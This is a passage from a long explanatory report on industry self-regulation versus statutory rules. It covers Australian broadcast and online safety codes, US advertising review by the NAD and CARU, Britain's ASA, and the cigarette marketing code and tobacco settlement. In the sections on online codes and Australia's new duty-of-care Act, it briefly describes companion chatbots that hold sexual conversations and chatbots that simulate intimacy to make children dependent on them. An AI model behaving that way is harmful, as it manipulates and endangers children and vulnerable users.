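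UTS explains that before the stations could be fined, they would have to break the new condition, ACMA would have to formally direct them to fix the problem, and they would have to disobey that direction. Had ACMA imposed the condition in 2020, when the same programme broke the same rule, it could have sought a fine for the 2024 broadcasts. ACMA's chair, Nerida O'Loughlin, defended the conditions on the ground that further breaches would now "attract strong enforcement action that was not otherwise available". She is right, but this also confirms how little ACMA could do before. ACMA later obtained a second undertaking because the stations had not answered complaints on time. The Melbourne station failed to answer nine of its 15 complaints within 30 business days, according to ACMA's *Enforcement action against Kyle & Jackie O Show licensees for complaint-handling breaches* (2026).

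Penalties appear to be rare. ACMA's *Action on content complaints and investigations* (2026) covers January to March 2026, when ACMA made 19 assessments, opened four investigations and finished two. One found that the public broadcaster, the ABC, had breached its rules on accuracy and impartiality. The KIIS licence conditions were the only enforcement action in the quarter, and ACMA sought no fines. Three months is a small sample, but the pattern would probably be similar over a longer period, since a fine for a code breach requires at least one further breach.

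### The same design online

The Online Safety Act gives ACMA's role to the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant. According to her office, eSafety, she must first ask the industry for a draft code and can register it only if it provides appropriate community safeguards. If it does not, she can write a binding standard instead.

In April 2022 Inman Grant asked trade associations to draft codes for eight branches of the online industry to deal with the worst illegal material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist videos. The drafts were due in September, but she moved the deadline to November and then, according to eSafety, let the associations resubmit by 31 March 2023. She accepted five of the eight. She held back the search engine code because it did not cover the generative AI that search companies had begun to add, and registered a new version in September 2023.

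eSafety announced in 2023 that its Commissioner had refused to register the other two codes. One covered messaging, dating sites and online games, and the other covered apps, websites and online storage such as Apple's iCloud. She thought neither gave adequate safeguards, partly because the drafts did not commit storage and email services to looking for known images of child abuse. She then wrote standards for both parts of the industry.

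The second round, which began in July 2024, covered material that adults may see but children should not. HSF Kramer's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* (2025) lists pornography, self-harm material and simulated gambling among the subjects. In April 2025 Inman Grant told the associations that none of their drafts met the test and gave them until 20 May to improve them. She registered three in June. Everingham's *eSafety Commissioner to register three adult content codes* reported that she wanted further commitments on the rest, including those covering AI systems. By September the industry had conceded enough for her to register the last six. She wrote no standards in this round, though the industry knew from the start that she was willing to.

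| Rules | Branches covered | Registered | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five codes on illegal material | Social media, app stores, hosting, internet access, equipment | June 2023 | December 2023 |
| One code on illegal material | Search engines | September 2023 | March 2024 |
| Two standards on illegal material | Messaging, dating and games; apps, websites and storage | June 2024 | December 2024 |
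| Three codes on age-restricted material | Hosting, internet access, search engines | June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Six codes on age-restricted material | App stores, equipment, social media (two codes), messaging and games, apps and websites | September 2025 | March 2026 |

The dates in the first three rows come from eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety*, and those in the last row come from its *Online Safety Codes and Standards*. Unlike the NAB's code, a registered code binds every company in its branch of the industry, including those that don't belong to an association.

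By July 2026 the maximum penalty was A$54.6 million. As in broadcasting, a standard is easier to enforce than a code. The commissioner can go straight to the Federal Court when a company breaks a standard, but when it breaks a code she must first direct it to comply, and it becomes liable for a penalty if it disobeys. This extra step is a much smaller obstacle than the process for fining a broadcaster.

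### Generative AI and companion chatbots

The 2024 standard for apps and websites covers AI services that people could use to make child abuse images, as well as platforms that distribute AI models for download. The age-restricted codes added duties for chatbots from 9 March 2026. According to Particle.news' *Australia Registers Enforceable Online Safety Codes Targeting AI Chatbots and Harmful Content*, high-risk chatbots must verify users' ages, and general-purpose chatbots must have controls that block sexual or self-harm conversations. Age verification matters most for companion chatbots, which companies design to act as a friend or romantic partner, and some of which will hold sexually explicit conversations.

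An inspector can test the age check by trying to open an account. The controls on a general-purpose chatbot are much harder to judge, because a user can phrase the same request in many ways and the model may answer differently each time. ACUS identified this difficulty when it asked for rules that can be applied objectively, and the codes only partly avoid it.

The commissioner first used these rules against an AI company in September 2025, when she formally warned the British operator of "nudify" sites, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Australian schoolchildren had used such images against classmates. The company blocked Australian users two months later. In October 2025 she used a separate power to make four companion chatbot companies, including Character.AI, explain how they protected children. When the age-restricted codes took effect, eSafety promised enforcement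 against "systemic non-compliance". It accepts complaints about breaches of the codes but does not resolve individual disputes, so a person harmed by a chatbot cannot get compensation this way.

### Enforcement in court

The first Federal Court case under the codes and standards came in July 2026 and concerned the messaging service Telegram. After a year-long investigation, eSafety alleged that Telegram had broken the messaging standard and had left videos of terrorist executions up for as long as three weeks after Australian users reported them. It also alleged that recordings of the mass shootings in Christchurch and Buffalo, both well known to platforms, had been on the service for almost three months before Telegram removed them. It further objected that Telegram's terms of service did not prohibit such material on every part of the platform.

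The Conversation's *Australia's online watchdog is taking messaging app Telegram to court* reported that Telegram rejected the allegations and said it would contest them. Telegram said it had blocked more than 150,000 terrorist-related communities and removed more than 200 million pieces of terrorist content. These totals do not address the allegations about particular videos, but the court may have to decide a question they raise, which is how much illegal material a service with over a billion users can miss and still comply with the standard.

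Earlier cases tested the commissioner's other powers. In May 2024 the Federal Court refused to extend an order that X, formerly Twitter, hide a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church from users worldwide. The judge held that a removal notice could require only reasonable steps, and that global removal went beyond them. The commissioner dropped the case the next month. She won a separate case over her power to demand information, in which X argued that it did not have to answer a notice addressed to Twitter Inc., which had ceased to exist after a merger. The Federal Court rejected this argument in October 2024, and an appeal failed in July 2025. Telegram has challenged a penalty for answering a similar notice late, a case that MLex's *Telegram* page tracks.

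These rulings probably affect the codes' reach, although they did not change the text. Most companies the codes bind are foreign. The 2025 ruling makes it harder for them to avoid a duty by reorganising, and the 2024 ruling makes it unlikely that an Australian code could control what people in other countries see.

### Slow drafting and industry influence

Critics of the codes complain that drafting takes too long. ACMA asked the broadcasting associations to review their codes in 2022, and the first new one, for community radio, did not appear until October 2024, according to AdNews' *ACMA creates new rules for community radio* (2024). The commercial radio code followed in February 2026. At that point the television stations' code was still largely the 2015 version, and the codes for community television and some small radio services dated from 2011.

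The first five online codes took 20 months to go from request to taking effect, and the two standards took 32. The chatbot duties also took 20 months, a long time for a product that changes so quickly. eSafety said it had extended the deadlines at the industry's request so that the codes could take account of other rules, including Australia's minimum age for social media accounts. Still, the associations gained from each extension because their members did not have to comply in the meantime.

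The other common complaint is that industry writes rules that suit itself. Free TV's revised code, submitted in March 2025, would have extended the hours for programmes classified M, for mature audiences, and for the alcohol advertising allowed with them. The Foundation for Alcohol Research and Education (FARE), a campaign group, estimated that this would add up to 800 hours of alcohol advertising a year. ACMA rejected the code in June, citing particular concern about the longer M-rated hours and the alcohol advertising that came with them (ACMA 2025).

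This refusal and eSafety's refusal of two online drafts are the regulators' best reply. But refusing a code leaves the old one in place. The old television code already exempted sport from the limits on alcohol advertising, and campaigners most wanted to end that exemption. Children and Media Australia's *CMA submission to alcohol advertising review* (2026) argued that commercial television was unlikely to fix the code and asked ACMA to write a standard. ACMA instead opened a review in 2026. The evidence will go to the industry for another draft and to ACMA "to assess whether strengthened regulatory intervention is required" (ACMA 2026). When ACMA takes more than a year to decide whether to replace a bad draft, the industry has little reason to hurry.

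### A statutory duty in place of the online codes

On 25 November 2026 Parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Act. It requires online services, including AI chatbots, to take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment. It also raises the maximum penalty to A$109 million or 5 per cent of a company's global revenue. The House of Representatives had extended the bill's definition of harm to cover chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them, as Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reported. Some parts of the Act were in force by early December, including a power to order the removal of nudify apps.

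The government had long intended the duty to replace the codes, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety*. The September draft, in the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), would have repealed both the online codes and the standards a year after royal assent. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) confirms that the final law supersedes the online codes. The broadcasting codes remain, but the chatbot codes will have lasted less than two years if the final Act kept the draft's timetable.

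The Act also lets people sue, whereas only the commissioner could go to court under the industry-drafted codes. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University in Melbourne, argued in a university press release that regulators' fines may not always be enough to change the largest technology companies, and that private lawsuits hold them to account more directly (So, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*, 2026).

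The most prominent objection to the Act is that it will make companies remove lawful speech. The same argument applies to the codes, because a service risks a large fine if it leaves up harmful material but risks only annoying its users if it blocks too much. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reported that the American ambassador, David Brat, said vaguely defined harms and heavy penalties would "push platforms to censor lawful speech". The communications minister, Anika Wells, replied that the law was about protecting children, had nothing to do with expressing an opinion, and would exempt low-risk small businesses.

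The government's impact analysis gave the objection more weight. It acknowledged that even low-risk services might moderate more strictly than intended, and relied on official guidance to prevent this. Detailed codes probably had an advantage here, because a company that knows exactly what it must block has less reason to block similar material. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the Act if his party wins the 2028 election. The codes may also be gone by then, in which case repeal would leave Australia without either the Act or the codes unless Parliament restored the codes.

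## Advertising self-regulation in the United States and Britain

Industry rules for advertising have lasted much longer than Australia's online codes, which the country is replacing only a few years after registering them. The British industry set up the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) in 1962, and the American industry founded the National Advertising Division (NAD) in 1971 in response to calls for government regulation. Both still decide cases. Participation in the NAD is voluntary, but it can refer cases to the Federal Trade Commission. The ASA co-regulates radio and television advertising with Ofcom, the statutory regulator.

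### How an NAD case works

The NAD judges whether advertisers can support the factual claims in their national advertising, including packaging and their own websites. It belongs to a non-profit organisation, BBB National Programs, which is independent of the government. According to BBB National Programs, any company, consumer or campaign group can file a challenge. A case then runs as follows:

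1. The challenger pays a fee that rises with its revenue and chooses a track. Fast-Track SWIFT handles a single simple issue in 20 business days. On the standard and complex tracks, the NAD decides 20 or 30 business days after its final meeting with the parties.
2. The advertiser sends in its evidence. It has to show a reasonable basis for the claim, so the challenger does not have to prove the claim false.
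3. The NAD decides which claims the evidence supports, recommends that the advertiser modify or drop the rest, and publishes a summary.
4. A party that disagrees can turn to the National Advertising Review Board (NARB), where five people from advertisers, agencies and universities hear the appeal. A challenger needs permission to appeal.
5. If the advertiser refuses to take part or to comply, the NAD refers the case to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and announces this in a press release. It may also report the advertisement to the platform that carried it, such as Facebook.

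The NAD also opens about a fifth of its cases itself, after monitoring the market. It looks for claims that consumers cannot check, that target vulnerable people or that raise new issues. In every case the NAD can only make recommendations and cannot fine anyone or order a refund.

### The FTC's power over deceptive claims

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, an advertisement is deceptive if a statement or omission in it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, and if the point is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC need not prove that the company meant to mislead. Since the 1970s it has also treated a factual claim as deceptive if the advertiser had no reasonable basis for it at the time. The National Advertising Division (NAD) applies the same principles,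 so an advertiser that loses there has some reason to fear losing to the FTC as well.

The FTC can order a company to stop, and breaking such an order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. But in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously took away the agency's usual way of winning refunds for consumers. A company that breaks only the general ban and is not already under an order now often risks little more than an order to stop. The investigation is still expensive, and it can lead to class actions and action by state attorneys general.

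The ruling does not seem to have driven advertisers away from the NAD. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives an average of 12 referrals a year from 2013 to 2020 and five a year from 2021 to 2024. If advertisers had stayed in the forum mainly for fear of having to pay refunds, refusals, and therefore referrals, should have risen after 2021. Referrals did rise later, from five in 2023 to nine in 2024 and, counted the same way, 12 in 2025, but that is a slow response to a ruling that advertising lawyers knew about at once.

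The outcomes of referrals are harder to establish, because FTC investigations are not public and the agency does not always write a letter when it closes one. It has published letters resolving more than 100 referrals since 2006. Two of the nine advertisers referred in 2024 went back to the NAD.

### The 2025 figures

The National Advertising Division closed 143 cases in 2025, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026).

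| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Claims substantiated (SUB) | 6 |
| Claims modified or discontinued (MOD/DISC) | 58 |
| Some claims substantiated, others modified or discontinued (S/M/D) | 28 |
| Administratively closed (AC) | 19 |
| Follow-up on compliance with an earlier decision (COM) | 20 |
| Follow-up that ended in referral to government (COM/RTG) | 4 |
| Referred to government (RTG) | 8 |

In 86 of the 92 cases in the first three rows, the advertiser was supposed to change something. This could mean the NAD is strict, but challengers also pay to file and presumably pick claims they expect to defeat, and some advertisers drop a claim without defending it.

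The COM label on 20 cases seems to mean only that the NAD checked for compliance, not that the advertiser complied. The NARB's list for 2025 marks its follow-up to a Verizon case against the mobile carrier T-Mobile as "Compliance", yet in January 2026 the board announced that T-Mobile had not complied (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Review Board Finds T-Mobile Failed to Comply with Panel Recommendations*, 2026). Four of the NAD's own 24 follow-ups ended in referral. Competitors had brought 23 of those 24 cases and the NAD had opened only one itself, so competitors appear to do most of the policing after a decision as well as before it.

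A body that reports on itself can show how many cases it handled and how many advertisers openly refused to cooperate, but not how many misleading advertisements nobody challenged or how many companies promised to change and then revived the claim in a new commercial. The 2025 report also contains a mistake that an auditor would probably have caught. Its summary table counts eight appeals as upheld, but its list of the same appeals has six upheld, one upheld in part and one overturned.

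Independent studies of whether advertisers follow NAD decisions are scarce. Researchers have looked more closely at a related programme, in which food companies pledged from 2006 to advertise only healthier products to children. The Better Business Bureau organisation that ran it reported excellent compliance. But Dale Kunkel and colleagues found that about 80 per cent of the food advertisements aimed at children on television in 2013 were for products in the poorest nutritional category, roughly the same share as before the pledges. Both findings can be true because the companies set their own nutritional standards.

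### Claims about AI products

The NAD opened its first AI cases in 2024. In one of them, Google unlisted a video that made its Gemini model look faster and easier to use than it was. In 2025 the NAD decided five monitoring cases on products sold with AI features: Apple Intelligence, Microsoft's Copilot, a Samsung refrigerator and two baby monitors. It handled one of the baby monitor cases with its sister body for children's advertising.

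The NAD found some of Apple's and Microsoft's claims supported and recommended changes to others. Microsoft had advertised productivity gains from Copilot, its assistant for office software, but the study behind the claim measured how productive users felt. Apple had advertised some features as available before releasing them. In the Samsung case and one baby monitor case, the advertiser changed or dropped claims. The NAD closed the other baby monitor case administratively.

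These cases needed no new rules because the NAD requires advertisers of AI, like those of any other product, to have evidence for a claim when they make it. The NAD could therefore act before any AI statute existed. Its process was still slow compared with a product launch, and the Apple decision came about seven months after the advertised iPhone was released. The cases also dealt mainly with what the products could do. The FTC's power extends to AI companies' promises about safety, which are harder to test than whether a feature is available.

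### A dispute at the NAD and a dispute in court

A company can also sue a rival over its advertisements under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute of 1946. It must show that the rival made a false or misleading statement of fact that was material to buyers and damaged the company's sales or reputation. Consumers cannot sue under the Act. Courts presume that a literally false statement deceived people, but a plaintiff challenging a true but misleading one usually needs a consumer survey to show that it did. A winner can get an injunction, the defendant's profits and up to three times its own losses.

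AT&T chose to challenge T-Mobile's claim that customers could "save on every plan" compared with the other big carriers at the NAD. On 16 January 2025 the NAD recommended that T-Mobile drop the claim (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Recommends T-Mobile Discontinue "Save On Every Plan"*, 2025). It decided a companion case about 20 per cent savings for families the same day.

POM Wonderful, a pomegranate juice seller, sued Coca-Cola in 2008 over a drink whose label featured the words "Pomegranate Blueberry". The drink contained 0.3 per cent pomegranate juice. Lower courts held that federal food-labelling rules blocked the claim, but the Supreme Court reversed them in 2014. A jury found for Coca-Cola in 2016.

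| | AT&T against T-Mobile at the NAD | POM against Coca-Cola in court |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to prove what | T-Mobile had to support its claim | POM had to prove that the label misled buyers |
| Time | Fast track, 20 business days | About seven and a half years |
| Cost | A filing fee and a short written case | Two appeals, expert witnesses and a jury trial |
| Remedy | A recommendation to drop the claim | None, though POM had sought damages |
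| Effect on others | Guides later NAD decisions, without legal force | The 2014 ruling binds every American court |

Although POM lost its case, the litigation established in 2014 that following the government's labelling rules does not protect food companies from a competitor's lawsuit. AT&T won quickly, but the effect was less certain. The NAD held three follow-up proceedings on AT&T's two cases before the end of 2025. Verizon brought its own case about similar savings claims, and in that case the NARB found that T-Mobile had not complied.

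Neither path pays customers, but a state settlement can. Hooke (2026), in *T-Mobile settlement that could give New Yorkers $38M in reimbursements*, reported that in October 2026 New York's attorney general announced a settlement that could return $38 million to T-Mobile customers over a price guarantee the company advertised in 2017.

### When the carriers turned on the NAD

Mobile carriers are among the NAD's heaviest users, and T-Mobile was the advertiser in 11 of the 2025 cases. In October 2025 AT&T launched a campaign about T-Mobile's record at the NAD. A commercial showed a fictitious newspaper with the headline "T-Mobile Most Challenged for Deceptive Ads", and AT&T said in a press release that the NAD had asked T-Mobile to correct its claims 16 times in four years.

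The NAD's procedures forbid the parties to use its cases for promotion, because companies would be less willing to take part if rivals could advertise their losses. The NAD ordered AT&T to withdraw a campaign that used its cases this way, according to BBB National Programs (2025). Six days later AT&T sued BBB National Programs in federal court in Texas, asking for a ruling that the campaign broke no rule and that most of the NAD's rules did not bind AT&T. T-Mobile then refused to take part in a new AT&T case about 5G capacity, citing the lawsuit, and the NAD referred the case to the FTC and state attorneys general.

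Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Drops Ad Watchdog Suit* (2025) reported that the NAD retracted its letter in December and AT&T dropped the suit. No judge decided whether a company that uses the forum is legally bound by its rules. The retraction suggests that the NAD either doubted its case or did not want to fund a long lawsuit against one of the country's largest advertisers.

The carriers took their advertising disputes to court in the summer of 2026. AT&T sued T-Mobile in August, and on 28 August it sued the cable company Charter for allegedly suggesting that its network was entirely fibre (Neenan, 2026, *AT&T Sues Charter for 'Fiber-Powered Internet' Ads*). T-Mobile countersued in September, accusing AT&T of the same tactics. Verizon and T-Mobile meanwhile agreed to drop a separate case (Neenan, 2026, *T-Mobile Countersuing AT&T for False Ads*).

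This quarrel may be temporary, since carriers were still using the NAD in early 2026. In February it decided a fast-track case for Verizon about T-Mobile's claims on in-flight Wi-Fi. But the NAD cannot stop a company with enough money from using whichever forum suits it.

### Children's advertising and the privacy safe harbour

The industry set up the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU) in 1974 to apply stricter guidelines to advertising aimed at children. Like the NAD, it is part of BBB National Programs, but it handles far fewer cases. It had six in 2024. Three ended with changes, and it closed the other three administratively. The only privacy case that year concerned KidGeni, a service that lets children make pictures with AI.

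CARU's work on privacy has a firmer legal basis than its work on advertising. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires websites and apps to get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect personal information from children under 13. Under the act's safe harbour, the law treats a company that follows industry guidelines approved by the FTC as complying with the government's rule. The FTC approves guidelines only if they protect children at least as well as the rule does and the industry body that submits them checks and disciplines its members. In 2001, CARU's programme became the first that the FTC approved.

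The FTC can also punish false claims of membership. CARU removed the games company Miniclip from the programme in 2015, but the company kept claiming to belong until 2019. In 2020 it settled FTC charges that this was deceptive. CARU's own sanction, expulsion, had no effect until the FTC acted.

The safe harbour gives companies a much stronger reason to join than a seal does, but the programmes compete for paying members and may lose them by being strict. In 2018 Irwin Reyes and colleagues tested 5,855 free children's apps for Android phones and found that most were potentially breaking the privacy law. Apps certified by a safe-harbour programme did little better than the rest. Aristotle International's programme withdrew in 2021 after FTC staff raised concerns that it was not monitoring its members properly. The FTC changed its rule in 2025 to make the programmes publish their members' names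 and report more to the agency.

### The British model

Britain started with a stricter division between media. Parliament regulated television advertising by statute from the launch of commercial television in 1955, while print and poster advertising had no regulator of its own. In 1961 the industry formed a committee to write a code, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) followed in 1962 as a separate body to judge complaints under it. A government committee on consumer protection, which was then considering whether Britain needed a public regulator for advertising, decided that the industry's scheme deserved a chance.

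The scheme covers every advertiser, whether or not it has signed up. Most members of the council that decides cases come from outside advertising. A voluntary levy of 0.1 per cent on advertising spending funds the scheme, and a separate body collects it so that the ASA does not know who has paid. British courts have accepted since 1989 that they can review the ASA's decisions, because it performs a public function.

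In November 2004 Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, contracted out the regulation of radio and television advertising to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA). An industry committee writes the broadcast code and needs Ofcom's approval to change it. Stations' licences require them to obey ASA rulings, and Ofcom can fine a station that doesn't or, in the worst case, revoke its licence. Ofcom has since renewed the arrangement.

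The ASA has no such power over other advertisers. Its main sanction is to publish a ruling, which newspapers often report. It can also ask media owners to refuse the advertisement, have search engines remove paid links to it, and require an offender to submit its posters for approval in advance. The ASA refers persistent offenders to a public authority. In 2008 it referred the airline Ryanair to the Office of Fair Trading after repeated breaches. Trading Standards, the consumer protection officers of local government, have since taken over that role. Legal enforcement became stronger in April 2025, when the Competition and Markets Authority gained the power to fine companies up to 10 per cent of global turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first.

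In its report for 2024, the ASA counted almost 34,000 advertisements that companies had changed or withdrawn. Most came from its own searches, in which an AI system scanned about 28 million advertisements. This total is not directly comparable with the NAD's 143 cases, because one breach repeated across hundreds of posts can add hundreds to the British figure, while an NAD case can cover a whole campaign.

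### Why these systems outlasted the broadcasters' codes

Competitors brought 106 of the National Advertising Division's 143 cases in 2025. They have a strong reason to complain, because a rival's false comparison of prices or performance takes customers away from them. Broadcasters had no similar reason to report violations of the National Association of Broadcasters' limits on advertising time, since a station that ran too many commercials mainly annoyed its own viewers.

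The FTC can also act against advertisers that don't take part in the NAD's process, so a company gains little by staying outside it. Political support for the NAD has been steady too. In 2024, under President Biden, a senior FTC official called it a model self-regulatory organisation. In 2025, under President Trump, Commissioner Mark Meador wrote that "the FTC enforces advertising laws, and the NAD enforces advertising norms." Both remarks appear in the NAD's own annual reports, which are likely to favour praise, but agencies under both administrations continued to accept its referrals.

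The NAD's rules roughly match what the law already requires, so an honest advertiser loses nothing by following them. An agreement among competitors not to lie does not restrict supply, so the antitrust objection that defeated the NAB's time limits has much less force against the NAD's rules. The NAB's code, like the cigarette makers' code of the 1960s, restricted advertising that was otherwise legal.

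The British case makes this last explanation less convincing on its own. The ASA enforces rules that go well beyond consumer law, including a 2019 ban on harmful gender stereotypes, and these have survived too. The British system instead has the cooperation of the media. An advertiser may not care about a ruling, but it needs newspapers, broadcasters and search engines to carry its advertisements, and most of them act on the ASA's decisions.

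## Cigarette marketing under an industry code and under a court settlement

American cigarette companies have twice agreed not to aim their marketing at young people, first in the Cigarette Advertising Code of 1964, which they wrote themselves, and again in the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, which they negotiated with state attorneys general. Few other cases allow so close a comparison of a code with a lawsuit, because the product, the main companies and the forbidden conduct were largely the same. The comparison is still imperfect, since Americans' views of smoking changed a great deal in the 34 years between the two agreements.

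### A code to head off a warning rule

On 11 January 1964 a committee advising the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health doctor, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. A week later the FTC proposed a rule requiring a strong health warning on every cigarette packet and in every advertisement. The rule would also forbid advertisers to imply that smoking was healthy, or to imply without proof that one brand was less dangerous than another.

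According to *Decision and Aftermath* (Pontius, 1966), a master's thesis on the code, the companies feared the warning in advertisements most. At hearings in March they argued that only Congress could make such a rule, and told the FTC they were already working on a code. Senator Maurine Neuberger called self-regulation "at best fantasy and at worst a dilatory tactic". Nine manufacturers announced the code a few weeks later. TIME reported that they had first checked quietly with the Justice Department about antitrust law, which later caused the NAB considerable trouble.

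On paper the code was much stricter than anything the broadcasters had. An administrator with no financial interest in tobacco had to approve each advertisement before it ran. He could fine a company up to $100,000 per violation, roughly $1 million in today's money, and make the breach public. The rules on youth were detailed:

- Companies could not advertise in comics, in school or college media, or on programmes directed mainly at people under 21.
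- Models had to be at least 25 and look it.
- Advertisements could not use athletes' testimonials or suggest that smoking was essential to social success or sexual attraction.

Under the code, a health claim needed either a disclaimer or sound scientific evidence that the administrator accepted. In June the companies appointed as administrator Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, whom TIME's *Tobacco* called a "smoke warden".

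The FTC went ahead with its rule, which EBSCO says was due to take effect on 1 January 1965, but that year Congress passed a statute that required packets to warn that smoking "may be hazardous to your health" and barred the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements until July 1969. Pontius credits the code with helping to win this delay. The FTC's chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, had told congressmen that a warning on packets might save the companies many lawsuits. He proved partly right, as the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the 1969 statute that replaced the 1965 one blocked many smokers' claims that the companies had failed to warn them.

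### How the code came apart

In March 1966 the FTC reversed its position and told the companies that they could state tar and nicotine amounts in their advertisements. Lorillard, the maker of Kent, resigned from the code within a week. The code's sections on health claims soon disappeared, and Meyner's office closed on 1 August 1970 without a public announcement.

Those two facts come from a petition by Warren Braren, a former manager of the New York office of the NAB's Code Authority. Senator Frank Moss placed the petition in the Congressional Record (1970). Braren thought the code weak, but he listed what it had kept out of advertisements while it lasted: diagrams of filters, menthol cigarettes displayed on ice or snow, and mentions of "activated charcoal". By 1970 a Lark advertisement was comparing the cigarette's filter to a gas mask. The code therefore changed some health claims for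 a time, although Dixon saw "no material improvements" in cigarette advertising and Pontius thought most brands had kept their old themes.

The FTC economist John Calfee doubted that rules against health claims helped smokers at all. In *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970*, Calfee (1985) reasoned that a single company can gain by reminding smokers of the danger and offering a milder brand, but that such advertising hurts the industry as a whole because it frightens people. The companies therefore share an interest in staying silent about health, though each is tempted to break the silence. His main evidence was that from 1957 to 1960, while the FTC tolerated claims about tar, the average tar and nicotine content of the cigarettes sold fell by more than a third. Progress slowed after the FTC arranged an industry-wide agreement to end such claims.

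Calfee's theory explains why the health rules were dropped first and why a smaller company was the first to leave. It is a less convincing defence of tar advertising, because smokers of low-tar brands tend to inhale more deeply or smoke more to get the same nicotine. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* reports that in 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler, ruling in a federal racketeering suit, ordered the companies to tell the public that low-tar and "light" cigarettes did not significantly reduce harm. The corrective advertisements did not appear on television and in newspapers until November 2017.

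The code's rules on youth remained in it longer, but nobody enforced them. *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States* (Richards, Tye and Fischer, 1996) reviewed the advertising since 1964 and concluded that the companies had regularly violated the code's main provisions in letter and spirit. The companies' 1990 revision contained no enforcement provisions, yet they continued to cite the code as evidence that they did not need regulation. Tye had founded a campaign group against teenage smoking, so the review was hardly neutral, but the companies' own files later supported much of it.

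Without an administrator, the code could miss cases like Joe Camel, R.J. Reynolds's cartoon mascot. It required people in drawings to look at least 25, a rule that could not usefully be applied to a camel. In 1991 Paul Fischer, one of the three reviewers, and colleagues reported that 91 per cent of the six-year-olds they tested matched the camel with cigarettes. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (1996) complained that the company was still using him to promote free concert tickets and trips to Las Vegas parties. The code had also never limited how much the companies spent. TIME put their advertising at about $200 million a year in 1964, and the Institute of Medicine's *Growing up Tobacco Free* (1994) put advertising and promotion at $4.6 billion in 1991. Inflation accounts for part of the increase, and the second figure covers more kinds of marketing.

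### Braren's testimony and the broadcast ban

Broadcasters had their own cigarette rules. The NAB amended its television code in January 1964 so that commercials would not present smoking to young people as a habit worth imitating, and it added guidelines in 1966. In September 1966, staff working under Braren finished a confidential report, which the NAB did not publish. It concluded that the commercials still presented smoking as worth imitating, because they showed an adult world that adolescents aspired to.

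In the spring of 1969, with the ban on FTC action about to expire, the NAB's president, Vincent Wasilewski, assured a House committee that broadcasters were reviewing cigarette commercials. The committee voted 22 to 5 for a bill that would have kept federal agencies from regulating the advertising for another six years. Braren, whose superior had by then asked him to resign, gave the report to the press. On 10 June he testified to the committee that effective self-regulation was "virtually nonexistent" and that the Code Authority had not applied its cigarette guidelines since April 1968. He said that at a 1967 meeting an NBC vice-president had told the staff to leave cigarette commercials alone, for fear that any action would end in their removal from television.

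Wasilewski, also under oath, replied that the Code Authority had questioned commercials for nine brands in 1968 and four so far in 1969. Even if this was true, it did not answer the report's point that commercials that passed review still made smoking attractive to teenagers. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce (1969) printed the whole report with the hearing.

The Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act, which President Nixon signed in 1970, then banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 2 January 1971, as the NAB had feared. Broadcasters challenged the ban in court and lost. PTC (2015), a television campaign group's obituary of Braren, calls his disclosures crucial to the ban. That probably gives him too much credit, because the FCC had proposed its own ban months before he testified, but he did make it hard to argue that Congress should leave the matter to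 the industry.

The cigarette companies had a reason not to fight the ban on broadcast advertising very hard. Since 1967 the FCC had applied the fairness doctrine to cigarettes, so stations had to broadcast anti-smoking messages free of charge. In the spring of 1969 NBC was running about one for every five cigarette commercials in prime time. When the commercials stopped, stations no longer had to run the free messages, and the companies moved their money to newspapers, magazines and billboards. The ban has lasted more than 55 years.

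### From medical bills to a settlement

For four decades smokers sued the companies and almost always lost, often because jurors thought that they had chosen the risk. In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Michael Moore, tried a different plaintiff, the state itself. His argument was as follows:

1. Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, pays to treat illnesses that smoking causes, and the state bears part of the cost.
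2. The state never chose to smoke, so the companies cannot answer that it accepted the risk.
3. The companies kept the profits while concealing the danger, so they should reimburse the taxpayers.

More than 40 states eventually sued. Many added claims under consumer protection and antitrust laws, which let them ask for limits on marketing as well as money. No jury decided whether the theory was sound. Minnesota's case came closest, but it settled in May 1998 as the jury was about to deliberate.

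Internal documents were a major reason the companies agreed to negotiate. A paralegal, Merrell Williams, had secretly copied files from a law firm working for Brown & Williamson, and they reached the press in 1994. In one, from 1963, the company's lawyer wrote that it was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". Minnesota then obtained some 30 million pages from the industry through discovery. Papers from a separate California suit over Joe Camel included a 1974 presentation in which R.J. Reynolds's marketing staff described people aged 14 to 24 as "tomorrow's cigarette business". The code's rules on youth still formally applied at the time. Meyner had been able to demand documents about a suspected breach, but his office had closed four years earlier.

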